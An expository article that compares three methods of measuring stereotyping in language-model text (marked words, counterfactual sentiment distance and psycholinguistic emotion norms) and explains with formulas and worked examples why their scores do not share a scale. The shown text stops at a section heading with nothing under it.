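# Why stereotyping metrics built on different methods do not share a scale

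## Three ways to measure stereotyping, and the problem of comparing them

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of human writing, which is full of stereotypes about groups such as women, immigrants and accountants. Some of those stereotypes reappear in what the model writes. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 for first-person descriptions of imagined people. It gave an Asian woman almond-shaped eyes, a petite frame and a soft golden glow, and a white man pale skin that reddens when he isn't careful with sunscreen. Neither description is hostile, but "petite" and "almond-shaped" recur so often in the descriptions of Asian women that together they form a stereotype.

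Researchers try to measure stereotyping in several ways. One method counts the words that set a group's descriptions apart, another measures how far the sentiment of texts shifts when the group changes, and a third averages the emotional ratings of single words. Their scores are on different scales, so nobody can say whether 14 distinguishing words are worse than a sentiment gap of 0.15.

### Stereotyping as a harm

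Researchers define stereotyping in different ways. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, describe it as the tendency to assign to all members of a group features that only a few of them share. Under this definition the fault is over-generalization, so a stereotype about accountants counts as much as one about an ethnic minority. Cheng and colleagues also require that the trait have a documented association with the group and that the association reinforce an existing social hierarchy. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, a study of software that labels photographs, combine the two ideas and define stereotypes as over-generalized beliefs that reproduce harmful hierarchies. None of these definitions requires the belief to be unflattering.

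A bank that turns down a loan applicant because of her race causes an allocational harm, because it denies her a resource. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, and it can occur without anyone being denied a resource. Katzman and colleagues, who take the distinction from earlier work by Solon Barocas and others, place representational harm in what people come to believe about a group, and so in the group's standing in society. One of their examples is a search engine that returns more pictures of men than of women for the word "doctor". The harm affects every member of the group, including those who never used the search engine. Stereotyping is one type of representational harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists it alongside demeaning, erasing and alienating groups, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and treating social categories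 as fixed essences.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) contrasts schemes that treat the harm in stereotyping as a kind of system behaviour with one that treats it as an effect in the world. The metrics discussed here all measure behaviour, meaning the text itself. Word counts cannot show whether any reader came to think less of a group.

### Constructs and metrics

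Stereotyping is a construct, meaning something researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. A metric is a fixed procedure that turns model outputs into a number or a list. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the gap between the two by comparing height with socioeconomic status. A ruler measures height with small errors, and if the ruler has no systematic bias, these average out over many readings. Researchers have to infer socioeconomic status from something observable, such as income. A wealthy artist who earns little then gets the wrong score even when the income is recorded accurately, because the error comes from assuming that income can stand for status.

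Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should turn a vague idea into a written definition before choosing a procedure to measure it. The definition should spell out which observable features of a text count and why. Designers of bias tests often skip this step. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, inspected samples from four benchmarks (sets of test sentences with a scoring rule). One item, labelled as a test of racial stereotypes, opens with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon and then offers two sentences about an exchange student. Another swaps a Scottish racehorse for an American one. They estimated that between 0% and 58% of items, depending on the benchmark, had none of the faults they catalogued. Without a stated definition, two benchmarks labelled as tests of stereotyping can measure very different things.

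Researchers usually check whether two metrics capture the same construct by testing convergent validity, which means seeing whether their results agree. Jacobs and Wallach add that there must already be other grounds for trusting the reference metric, because two metrics with the same flaw will agree closely. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Wallach and colleagues point out that if two metrics rest on different definitions, their results may differ because of the definitions, the procedures, or both.

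### Three metrics

The marked-words method borrows an idea from linguistics. English marks a plural noun with an -s and leaves the singular bare. Similarly, American texts tend to mention a person's race when the person is not white, which makes white the unmarked default. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,700 descriptions from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, covering 15 combinations of race and gender. They then picked out the words that appear significantly more often for a given group than for the default, which they set as white for race and man for gender. The list for Black women includes "strength", "resilience" and "crown". The method produces a list like this for each group, and counting the words on it gives a number.

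Counterfactual sentiment distance compares the sentiment of a model's continuations of two prompts that differ in a single term. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 generate a thousand continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker, and a thousand more with "accountant" in place of "baker". An automatic classifier gave each continuation a sentiment score, which measures how positive it is. The metric is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions of scores, which is the smallest average amount the scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between baker and accountant was 0.13, and the baker's continuations were more positive.

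Psycholinguistic norms are ratings of single words for emotional qualities. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, applied them to model continuations of 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia. Psychologists had rated words for valence (roughly, pleasantness), arousal, dominance, joy, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. A neural network extends the ratings to words they had not rated, and a weighted average over the words gives the text a score on each of the eight qualities. Each score describes one text, so comparing two groups requires averaging the scores for each group and subtracting. Dhamala and colleagues offered the norms as one of several ways to examine bias, alongside sentiment and toxicity scores.

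### The case study

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, July 2025) compares these three metrics. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari cite a survey that counted 15 metrics for generated text alone, and they chose three that represent different families: comparing distributions of words, running a classifier over outputs, and looking words up in a lexicon. They then used a framework from political philosophy to examine what harm each metric captures and what assumptions it rests on about which differences in treatment are unjustified.

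They concluded that the three metrics "employ fundamentally incomparable methodologies and scales". They saw no clear way to compare a frequency of marked words with a distance between distributions or with a sentiment score. They also found no guidance on when to use each metric or whether the metrics can be meaningfully combined, and no threshold for an acceptable result on any of the three.

Truong and colleagues make a conceptual argument that the three metrics can't be compared, and report no run of all three on a common model. The argument takes up a few sentences, backed by a table of definitions and sample prompts. The definitions support it. If anything, the table understates the problem, because its examples show how easily the numbers can mislead even within a single metric. To illustrate the sentiment distance, Truong and colleagues use one continuation for each of two occupations,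 with scores of 0.97 and 0.17, and get a distance of 0.8. Huang and colleagues got 0.13 for the same pair from a thousand continuations each. The table also lists a low psycholinguistic score as a sign of negative association. That is true for valence or joy, but on the anger and fear scales the lowest score means neutral.

Huang and colleagues do define a fair model as one whose distance stays below a threshold, but they let the user choose the threshold and remark that law or regulators might define what counts as fair behaviour. Truong and colleagues would not want a universal threshold either. They say a chatbot that produces offensive text 1% of the time might be tolerable as a general assistant but unfit for deployment in mental health support. Somebody still has to set a threshold for each use before a developer can report that a model passes on two metrics and fails on the third.

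### Comparison and combination

The case study mixes two problems that are better treated separately. The first is comparison, which means determining whether a result on one metric is worse than a result on another, as with the 14 words and the distance of 0.15. The second is combination, which means determining whether several results can be merged into one verdict on a model.

Converting between metrics and combining their results into an overall judgment are separate problems. Suppose model A does better than model B on all three metrics. Anyone who trusts the metrics can prefer A without knowing how many marked words correspond to how much distance. But even if someone established that 14 marked words match a distance of 0.15, we still wouldn't know whether a model with both results is twice as bad as a model with one of them, or whether the two numbers measure the same fault twice.

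Two models are hard to rank when one produces fewer marked words and the other has a smaller sentiment distance. Even a single metric can be hard to interpret. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job is to evaluate language-model systems for such harms. One said that after running a tool, "you end up with a number", and then you have to decide when that number becomes a problem. Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers explain what a score of 0.3 means compared with 0.8, and publish the spread of scores on known datasets. The interviews show that some practitioners have this difficulty with a single metric, but the sample cannot show how common it is (cold emails to 73 practitioners led to only one interview).

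An auditor's main goal may be to rank models. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten instruments on ten frontier models and found that the instruments detected bias but ranked the models differently. Which model ranks best therefore depends partly on the instrument the auditor picks. Switching to simpler tests with right and wrong answers doesn't solve the problem. *StereoTales* (2026), a collection of about 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages, notes that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a standard question-answering test of bias, but that such models may still express biases in open-ended writing, the kind of text all three metrics were made for.

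Metrics can also disagree about whether a mitigation worked. Cheng and colleagues suspect that efforts to remove bias may have produced some of the flattering clichés they found, such as GPT-3.5's use of "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women. A mitigation that replaces hostile words with admiring ones would narrow a sentiment gap but could leave the list of marked words as long as before. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) describes a similar conflict between two studies. In one, models consistently matched "surgeon" with male names and "nurse" with female ones. In the other, a model gave equivalent scores to men's and women's résumés of comparable quality. Morehouse and colleagues write that the field has no system for reconciling such results, and they advise treating the conflict as information about the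 conditions under which bias appears.

### Different numbers, or different things

Two metrics can differ in their scales or in what they measure. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different units and zero points, but both measure temperature, so a simple formula converts one into the other. Height and weight are different quantities. Taller people generally weigh more, so height helps to predict weight, but no number of centimetres equals a kilogram.

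Rescaling fixes the first kind of mismatch. Dhamala and colleagues rescale valence within their own metric, from a scale of 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral, to one from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral. The conversion doesn't change the underlying ratings.

The metric in *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), a multilingual audit, has both problems. Models choose between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical answer ten times, and the metric scores how lopsided the choices are, from 0 for a five–five split to 1 for unanimity. A model that chose by tossing a fair coin would average about 0.25 instead of 0, because ten tosses seldom split evenly. An analyst can allow for this by reporting the coin-toss figure alongside the score. But the metric ignores direction, so ten stereotypical choices and ten counter-stereotypical choices both score 1, and no rescaling can recover the direction from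 the score.

The three metrics in the case study have the same problem. In one description, GPT-4 portrays a Black woman in terms of strength, resilience and pride. The marked-words method flags those words as part of a stereotype, while a sentiment classifier would rate them as positive. Putting both results on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't resolve that difference. The baker and the accountant are the reverse case. A sentiment gap between two occupations may be stereotyping as Abbasi and colleagues define it, but it is doubtful whether the gap reinforces any social hierarchy, as Cheng and colleagues require.

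Metrics that use different methods may still measure the same thing. Katzman and colleagues sorted the ways of measuring fairness in image labelling into five families and found that each could be used to measure all four of the representational harms they had identified. To tell whether two metrics measure the same thing, one has to compare the definitions behind them, where those exist. Jacobs and Wallach argue that when the definitions differ, the dispute is about values and people should openly treat it that way. Putting the dispute in mathematical terms makes it harder to follow for the people the system is most likely to affect.

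## How marked words are found and counted

The marked-words method uses a set of prompts to generate descriptions and a statistical test to produce word lists. Turning a list into a number is a separate step, which researchers have done in several ways that don't agree.

### Collecting the descriptions

Cheng and colleagues call each description a persona. They used six prompts, most of them as plain as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Please describe yourself." One longer prompt, borrowed from a study of human writers, asked for a text that didn't name the group but would convince readers that a member had written it. They acknowledge that this wording arguably encourages stereotypes, so they avoided it in most of their prompts.

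The 15 groups combine five races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary). Fifteen samples from each of the six prompts gave 90 personas per group and model, or 2,700 across the 15 groups and two models. The six prompts were analysed together because the top words did not differ significantly between them.

The GPT-3.5 personas date from December 2022 and the GPT-4 personas from May 2023, so the word lists describe the models as they were then. The method also requires a model that will write the requested personas. Cheng and colleagues also tried ChatGPT, which answered two of the prompts normally, but between 67% and 100% of its answers to the other four contained the phrase "language model", usually in a refusal.

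Researchers still use the procedure on newer models. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to five open models from the Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families, with the same 15 groups. "Petite" and "almondshaped" were still among the ten most frequent marked words for Asian women, as was "resilience" for Black women. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) applied the method to feedback that language models wrote on student essays.

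### Choosing the default

Gender, like race, has an unmarked default. For example, people say "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman. Cheng and colleagues chose White and man as the defaults because earlier research had found that both are the norm in web text. They list having to choose defaults before the analysis as a limitation. "Petite" means small compared with somebody, so it might not stand out with a different default.

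Later studies use different comparisons. *Marked Pedagogies*, which has no fixed default, compares feedback for a student the prompt describes as falling short of academic standards with feedback on the same essays for a student described as exceeding them. *InsideOut* (2025), a study of interview scripts written by language models, compares each culture's scripts with those of all the other cultures combined. Whether a word is marked therefore depends on the comparison, and the same word in the same text can be marked in one study but not in another.

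Naming the default group in a prompt may also distort the baseline. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) had models judge the sentiment of template sentences that differed only in the race they mentioned. Most of the models mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often when the sentence mentioned White people. They suspect that this reflects how rarely ordinary text says "White", rather than real hostility. They studied classification, so their result doesn't show that personas have the same problem. But if the word "White" in a prompt makes GPT-4 write oddly, the baseline changes, and so does every other group's list of marked words.

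### From word counts to a z-score

The statistical test comes from *Fightin' Words*, a political science paper in which Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. For speeches on abortion, subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's produced lists full of words like "the" and "to", because the rates of very common words fluctuate most. Taking ratios instead favoured rare words. Republicans' odds of using "April" were 7.4 times those of Democrats, compared with only 5.4 times for variants of "baby". Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn therefore divided each word's log-odds ratio by an estimate of its random error.

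For a word *w*, a group *i* and a default *j*, the log-odds ratio is

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{c_i}{N_i-c_i} - \log\frac{c_j}{N_j-c_j}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of times the word occurs in the group's texts plus $\alpha_w$, a number of imaginary extra occurrences. $N_i$ is the total number of words in those texts plus $\alpha_0$, the sum of the imaginary occurrences over the whole vocabulary. $c_j$ and $N_j$ are the same quantities for the default, with the same $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_0$. Each fraction is the word's odds, or its occurrences divided by those of all other words. If both groups use the word at the same rate, $\delta_w$ is zero.

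The imaginary occurrences are called a Dirichlet prior. An informative prior makes them proportional to how common each word is in a background collection of texts. Cheng and colleagues used the other texts in their dataset as this collection. Adding the same number of imaginary occurrences to both sets of texts brings the two odds closer together, so a word needs more evidence to stand out.

The variance of the estimate and the z-score are then

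$$\sigma_w^2 \approx \frac{1}{c_i}+\frac{1}{c_j}, \qquad z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sigma_w}$$

A word counts as marked if its z-score is above 1.96. If two groups really used a word at the same rate, its z-score would exceed 1.96 by chance about 2.5% of the time. The test applies to every word, so a vocabulary of 2,000 words with no real differences could yield around 50 marked words, or fewer with a strong prior. Monroe and colleagues call 1.96 the "familiar cutoff" and admit that it is unclear where to draw the line between words that matter and the rest.

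For a single group such as Asian people, Cheng and colleagues compare the personas only with the White ones. For Black women, they compare the personas with all the White ones and, separately, with all those of men, and keep only the words that pass both tests. They intend this intersection rule to capture stereotypes specific to people who belong to both groups, but it does so only roughly. The first word on the list for Black women is "her", which passes the comparison with White personas because only a third of those describe women.

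Other methods gave broadly similar top words. Cheng and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the group from the words in a persona, after removing explicit references to race and gender. Its accuracy was 96% for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. The models clearly describe the groups differently, however one interprets any particular word.

### Turning the list into a number

A longer list of marked words does not necessarily mean more stereotyping. GPT-4's full list for Asian personas has 27 words and its list for Latine personas has 60, with the same number of personas behind each. The 27 words include "an", presumably because "Asian" starts with a vowel. The 60 include "latino", "latina", "latin" and "latinx" as separate entries, as well as both "dance" and "dancing". Monroe and colleagues reduced words to their stems before counting, which would merge "dance" and "dancing".

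Truong and colleagues describe the method as measuring the "frequency" of marked words. That could refer to several different numbers:

- **The number of marked words.** Lutz and colleagues count the words on the list for each combination of group and prompt type. They read a higher count as a possible sign of less varied language and of greater distance from the default group.
- **The share of texts that contain certain words.** Lutz and colleagues also report the percentage of Black personas that contain words such as "resilience" or "strength". Someone has to choose the words first.
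- **A total of the z-scores.** Adding up the z-scores of the marked words would give more weight to the words with the strongest evidence. Monroe and colleagues did something related when they used the variance of z across all words to track how polarized the Senate's language was.

These numbers can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose each model writes 90 personas for a group and 90 for the default, and the prior is negligible. Model A has three marked words. The same 60 group personas contain all three words once, and each word occurs 10 times in the default set. Model B has six marked words. The same 10 group personas contain all six words once, and each word occurs twice in the default set.

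| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of marked words | 3 | 6 |
| Sum of their z-scores | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Share of the group's personas containing them | 67% | 11% |

Model B looks twice as bad as model A by the count, but model A looks six times as bad by the share of personas. The two measures disagree because model A repeats a narrow cliché in most of its descriptions, while model B has a wider set of clichés that it seldom uses.

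Some variants of the method can't produce a meaningful count. *InsideOut* ranks words by z-score and keeps a fixed number from the top, so every list has the same length. Its z-score also has a different zero point because the formula compares raw counts without dividing by the size of each collection. When the background is larger than the target, a word used at equal rates in both gets a negative score.

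### The effect of corpus size

The number of marked words also depends on how much text the researcher collects. Suppose a word occurs 12 times in the group's texts and 4 times in the default texts, where the two sets are equal in size and the prior is negligible. The log-odds ratio is close to the logarithm of 3, or 1.10, and the standard error is √(1/12 + 1/4), or 0.58. The z-score is about 1.90, which is too low for the word to count as marked.

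If both sets are doubled in size and the model stays the same, the word occurs on average 24 times against 8. The log-odds ratio is still 1.10, but the standard error falls to √(1/24 + 1/8), or 0.41, and z rises to about 2.69, so the word is now marked. In general, z grows with the square root of the amount of text. With enough text, even tiny differences pass the test: a word that occurs 1,050 times against 1,000 has a z-score of 1.10, but with ten times as much text its z-score is 3.49.

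A stronger prior delays this effect but does not remove it. Monroe and colleagues found that their fixed-size prior had almost no influence on topics with a great deal of speech. A prior taken from the texts under study grows with them, but the z-score still rises. If the analyst adds the pooled count of 16 to both sides in the first example, the z-score drops from 1.90 to 1.15, then rises to 1.63 when the texts double and to 2.30 when they double again.

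This makes the published lists hard to compare. For each model, Cheng and colleagues had 450 personas of women but only 90 of Black women. The GPT-4 list has 67 words for women and 18 for Black women, and the smaller sample would shorten the second list even if the stereotyping were equally strong. Words on the second list also had to pass two tests. The length limits differed between models too, at 150 tokens (words or parts of words) for GPT-4 and 256 for GPT-3.5.

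Response length also affects comparisons between newer models. Lutz and colleagues took equal numbers of responses from each model and found that OLMo-2-7B, one of the smallest, produced the fewest marked words, while Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B produced the most. But a model that writes longer responses will have more marked words even if its word choices are otherwise similar. In all five models, the number of marked words differed more between groups in self-descriptions than in social media bios, which are shorter. Longer texts also leave more room for stereotypes, so the larger differences may not come only from the effect of length on the count.

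Extra conditions help only partly. *Marked Pedagogies* requires a word to occur at least 30 times, which removes flukes but is easier to satisfy with more text. *StereoTales*, which looks for associations between characters' attributes rather than marked words, requires each association to be at least twice as frequent as chance would predict. This kind of minimum excludes trivial differences however large the sample is, but a small sample can still miss real differences.

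### Deciding which words are harmful

A fixed list of stereotypes would avoid some of these problems. The percentage of a text's words that are on the list doesn't systematically rise as the researcher collects more texts. Cheng and colleagues tried this with two lists from earlier psychological research, one of stereotypes about Black people and one about White people. By this measure, the models' personas contained more stereotypes than descriptions people wrote in response to the same prompt.

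The lists failed on GPT-3.5, whose White personas contained more words from the Black list than its Black personas did. The Black list includes "tall" and "athletic", which GPT-3.5 also used to describe White men. None of the list's hostile words, such as "criminal" and "lazy", appeared in the generated personas. The lists also missed the references to resilience and ancestral pride that were common in descriptions of Black women. Cheng and colleagues concluded that they needed a method that finds the words in the texts themselves.

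That flexibility also means the method finds differences of every kind. "Petite" is on the lists for women and for Asian people, and "shirt" is on the list for men. Each word adds one to a count, though Cheng and colleagues connect "petite" to a long history of portraying Asian women as exotic and submissive and make no such argument about "shirt". When they ran the method on short stories, the list for Asian characters was mostly names and places, including "mei", "takashi" and "beijing".

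The z-score doesn't separate these cases. Cheng and colleagues separated them by comparing the word lists with scholarship on race and gender, which was especially important because most of the words were positive in sentiment. Lutz and colleagues reused four of Cheng and colleagues' themes, such as resilience for Black personas, and warn against interpreting the number of marked words on its own. For *StereoTales*, 247 people in the UK rated 784 statistically significant associations, of which 118, or about 15%, met the study's threshold for harmful. The raters judged most of the associations benign, but the percentage doesn't apply to marked words because the associations were pairs of attributes.

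## How the sentiment and emotion of a text are scored

Marked words describe a whole collection of texts, while the other two metrics first score each text separately. The meaning of that score depends on the program that produces it.

### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest programs look words up in a list. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) introduced one called *VADER* for social media posts, and bias researchers still use it. They had ten people rate each of about 9,000 words, slang terms and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), and kept roughly 7,500. "Good" has a rating of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

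Five rules adjust the ratings to the context. Exclamation marks and capital letters strengthen a word, "extremely" raises its rating and "marginally" lowers it, and "not" reverses it. Words after "but" count for more than words before it. As Hutto, Klein and colleagues show in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the program adds up the adjusted ratings and converts the sum $s$ into a score between −1 and 1:

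$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+15}}$$

Because $s$ is a sum and not an average, longer texts tend to score closer to the extremes. A text whose only emotional word is "good" scores 0.44. With two such words it scores 0.70, and with ten it scores 0.98. A model that writes longer answers in the same pleasant tone therefore gets a more positive score.

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled positive, neutral or negative, then predicts the label of a new text. It can pick up on context that word lists don't cover, but it is hard to tell why it gave a text a particular score.

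A classifier usually outputs a label and a probability, which researchers have to turn into a single number. *From Minds to Models* (2026), which compares GPT models' responses across racial groups, kept the classifier's score when the label was positive, made it negative when the label was negative, and used 0 for every neutral text. If the classifier's score is a probability, it measures how sure the classifier is of its label, so a mildly positive text can score higher than a strongly positive one if it is easier to label. VADER scores also run from −1 to 1, but a VADER score of 0.9 means that the text contains a lot of positive language, so the two methods don't share a scale.

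### Regard

Sentiment is the tone of a whole text, which can differ from its attitude to the people in it. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) give the example of a sentence about a person known for his kindness who had died alone, which is sad but makes the person look good. They also ran two popular sentiment scorers on a sentence about someone who had worked as a pimp for 15 years, and both scored it as neutral.

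"The Woman Worked as a Babysitter: On Biases in Language Generation" proposed measuring regard, which is how positively or negatively a text makes a particular group look. To see whether sentiment could stand in for regard, the researchers had three annotators label each of 360 model-written texts for both qualities, with the group's name replaced by "XYZ". They kept the 302 texts on which a majority chose positive, neutral or negative.

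The annotators' sentiment and regard labels had a rank correlation of 0.95 in texts about a person's reputation and 0.70 in texts about occupations, where 1 would mean that both labels put the texts in the same order. VADER, which scores sentiment from a word list, had lower correlations with the regard labels, at 0.69 for reputation and 0.54 for occupations. Sentences about jobs contain few emotional adjectives, so VADER has few words to score even when readers look down on the job.

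Sheng and colleagues then trained a regard classifier on 212 of these texts. It was right about 78% of the time, but the test set had only 30 texts, so its true accuracy could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. In text generated by GPT-2, groups differed more in negative regard than in negative sentiment, and Sheng and colleagues concluded that sentiment may understate bias. The classifier's errors could also explain some of that difference. The classifier was trained only on texts about women, men, and Black, White, gay and straight people, so Dhamala and colleagues used it on BOLD only for gender and for African and European Americans.

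### Psycholinguistic norms

The norms in BOLD use eight scales. Valence, arousal and dominance run from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral, while joy, anger, sadness, fear and disgust run from 1 to 5, with 1 as neutral.

The neural network that fills in missing ratings uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Dhamala and colleagues leave out pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions because these words convey no emotion. They rescale the ratings so that neutral is 0 on all eight scales. The first three scales then run from −1 to 1, and the other five from 0 to 1.

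If a text has $n$ rated words with ratings $r_1$ to $r_n$, its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{|r_1|\,r_1 + |r_2|\,r_2 + \dots + |r_n|\,r_n}{|r_1| + |r_2| + \dots + |r_n|}$$

The weighted average of a text's word ratings weights each rating by its absolute value, so that many neutral words don't hide a few emotional ones. If a text has ten words with a fear rating of 0.05 and one with a rating of 0.8, the ordinary average is 0.12 and the weighted average is 0.51.

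The drawback is that the result depends on where zero falls on the scale. Suppose text A has two words with valence ratings of 9 and 1, and text B has two words both rated 6.

| | Text A (9 and 1) | Text B (6 and 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, neutral at 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weighted average, original 1–9 scale | 8.2 | 6 |
| Ordinary average, neutral at 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary average, original 1–9 scale | 5 | 6 |

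Moving the zero point of a rating scale can reverse the order of two texts under the weighted average. On the original scale, text A's two words are rated 9 and 1, so the first gets nine times the weight of the second, and A scores higher than B. With neutral at 0, the two ratings become 1 and −1 and cancel out, so B scores higher. The ordinary average puts B first on both scales. Changing only the unit doesn't affect the order under the weighted average, because doubling every rating doubles the score.

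Dhamala and colleagues present the formula before the rescaling but do not state which step comes first in the calculation. The rescaling presumably does, since their formula preserves minus signs and the original ratings have none. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) explicitly apply the formula to rescaled ratings in *MASCRDM*, a study of ways to reduce bias during training. They also add a small constant to the denominator, because a text of only neutral words would otherwise require dividing zero by zero.

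Even when the scale's zero is set correctly, a valence of 0 is ambiguous. A text with just two emotional words, the most pleasant and the most unpleasant possible, gets the same score as a text with no emotional content.

### From scores to proportions

Dhamala and colleagues sort the texts into sentiment classes instead of averaging their scores. A text with a VADER score of 0.5 or more counts as positive, one with −0.5 or less counts as negative, and the rest are neutral. They report the proportion of each group's texts in each class. For instance, 8.2% of the texts from prompts about African Americans were negative, compared with 7.5% for European Americans and 4.9% for Asian Americans.

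Percentages like these are easy to understand, but they discard most of the information in the scores. Texts scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both count as positive, and texts scoring 0.49 and −0.49 both count as neutral. A model's texts about a group could go from mildly warm to mildly cold without changing any of the percentages.

Researchers also choose the cut-off. Dhamala and colleagues chose theirs by trying VADER on some texts with known labels, and *About the Scoring*, a page in the vaderSentiment program's documentation, lists ±0.5 as typical. But Hutto and Gilbert used ±0.05 when they tested VADER's accuracy. The text whose only emotional word is "good" scores 0.44, so it is positive by their cut-off and neutral by BOLD's. Two exclamation marks would raise its score to 0.54 and make it positive by both.

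BOLD also reports the norms as proportions. In all four racial groups, about 95% of the texts counted as joyful, but only about a third had positive valence and almost none had high arousal. When nearly every text falls on the same side of a cut-off, the proportions can hardly differ between groups, even if the underlying scores do.

### Scoring a group without a comparison

An average or a proportion of sentiment or emotion scores describes a single group, whereas a list of marked words or a sentiment distance requires a second group for comparison. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, gives separate polarity scores for GPT-4o mini of 0.14 for the texts about women and 0.11 for those about men.

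One group's score is weak evidence of stereotyping on its own, and the choice of what to compare it with can change the conclusion. In *From Minds to Models*, the average sentiment was 0.60 for the European condition, 0.45 for African American, 0.27 for Middle Eastern and 0.35 for the control. All seven other groups scored lower than the European condition, but only the Middle Eastern and Indigenous Australian conditions scored lower than the control. With 42 responses per condition, those two differences are small enough to be due to chance.

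Zhang and colleagues treat zero as the ideal score, so they don't need to choose a comparison group. They had models complete BOLD's prompts and counted an average closer to zero as better on every scale, including joy. By this rule, a model with a valence of 0.3 for every group is worse than one with 0.1 for one group and −0.1 for another, even though only the second model treats the groups differently. By the same rule, one of the debiasing methods they tested failed on the Asian American texts, because it raised their average sentiment from 0.26 to 0.59.

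The rule can also give bad writing a better score. When Zhang and colleagues tried a stronger setting of another debiasing method, several bias indicators fell substantially, but the model's responses to BOLD prompts often stopped making sense. They left that setting out of their main comparison.

### Checking the scores against human judgment

Dhamala and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 1,960 texts from BOLD's gender prompts as positive, neutral or negative. At least three workers labeled each text, and the majority label counted as correct. VADER matched that label 80.6% of the time, and its rank correlation with the human labels was 0.52.

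The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks. The published averages imply that people judged about 76% of the texts to be neutral, so a program that labelled everything neutral would have been right almost as often. VADER did worst on negative texts, which matter most for detecting hostility:

| Human label | Share of these texts that VADER found | Share of VADER's labels that were right |
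|---|---|---|
| Positive | 56% | 64% |
| Neutral | 89% | 87% |
| Negative | 53% | 46% |

Crowd workers disagreed with more than half of VADER's negative labels. Hutto and Gilbert had found that VADER classified the sentiment of tweets better than individual human raters did. That result evidently doesn't hold for completions of Wikipedia sentences, at least with BOLD's cut-offs.

The norms have less support from human ratings. Dhamala and colleagues write in their introduction that crowd workers' ratings validated the metrics, but the three experiments they describe covered sentiment, toxicity and the gender of a text's words. None tested whether readers find a text with a high fear score fearful, and none tested regard.

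### Errors that differ between groups

If a scorer made the same mistakes for every group, comparing two groups would cancel some of them out. Mistakes that depend on the group are more serious because they can look like bias in the model. One way to check for them is to score sentences that differ only in the group they mention. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Black woman and a White man who both say they love a song. Any difference between the two sentiment scores comes from the scorer.

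Dhamala and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by replacing names with "Person" and terms such as "nurse" or "Buddhism" with "XYZ" before scoring. They acknowledge that other words in the prompt may still hint at the group.

Differences in writing style are harder to remove. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) found that word lists, machine-learning classifiers and large language models all underestimate the sentiment and emotions in texts by men. The finding doesn't directly apply to BOLD, whose texts are about men rather than by them. It is more worrying for personas, in which a model writes as a man or a woman. If the model imitates men's style well, the scorer could report a gap in emotion between the male and female personas that readers wouldn't notice.

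Using a language model as the scorer may introduce other biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better for 12 types of bias, including reactions to an answer's sentiment and to mentions of gender or race. Most of the models showed several of these biases severely, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, remained highly susceptible to several of them. However, choosing between answers is a different task from scoring sentiment, and newer models may do better at both.

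Swapping one scorer for another shows how much a result depends on the scorer. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) measured how much the sentiment of 22 models' responses changed with the gender in the prompt, first with a trained classifier and then with VADER. The values shifted slightly, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. This offers some reassurance to anyone who only wants to rank models on this measure. It can't rule out errors that both scorers share, such as the underestimation of men's emotions, which affects both word lists and classifiers.

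## How distances between groups' sentiment are computed

Once every text has a sentiment score, the simplest way to compare two groups is to subtract one group's average from the other's. Huang and colleagues' metric, counterfactual sentiment bias, compares the full distributions of scores instead.

### Swapping one word

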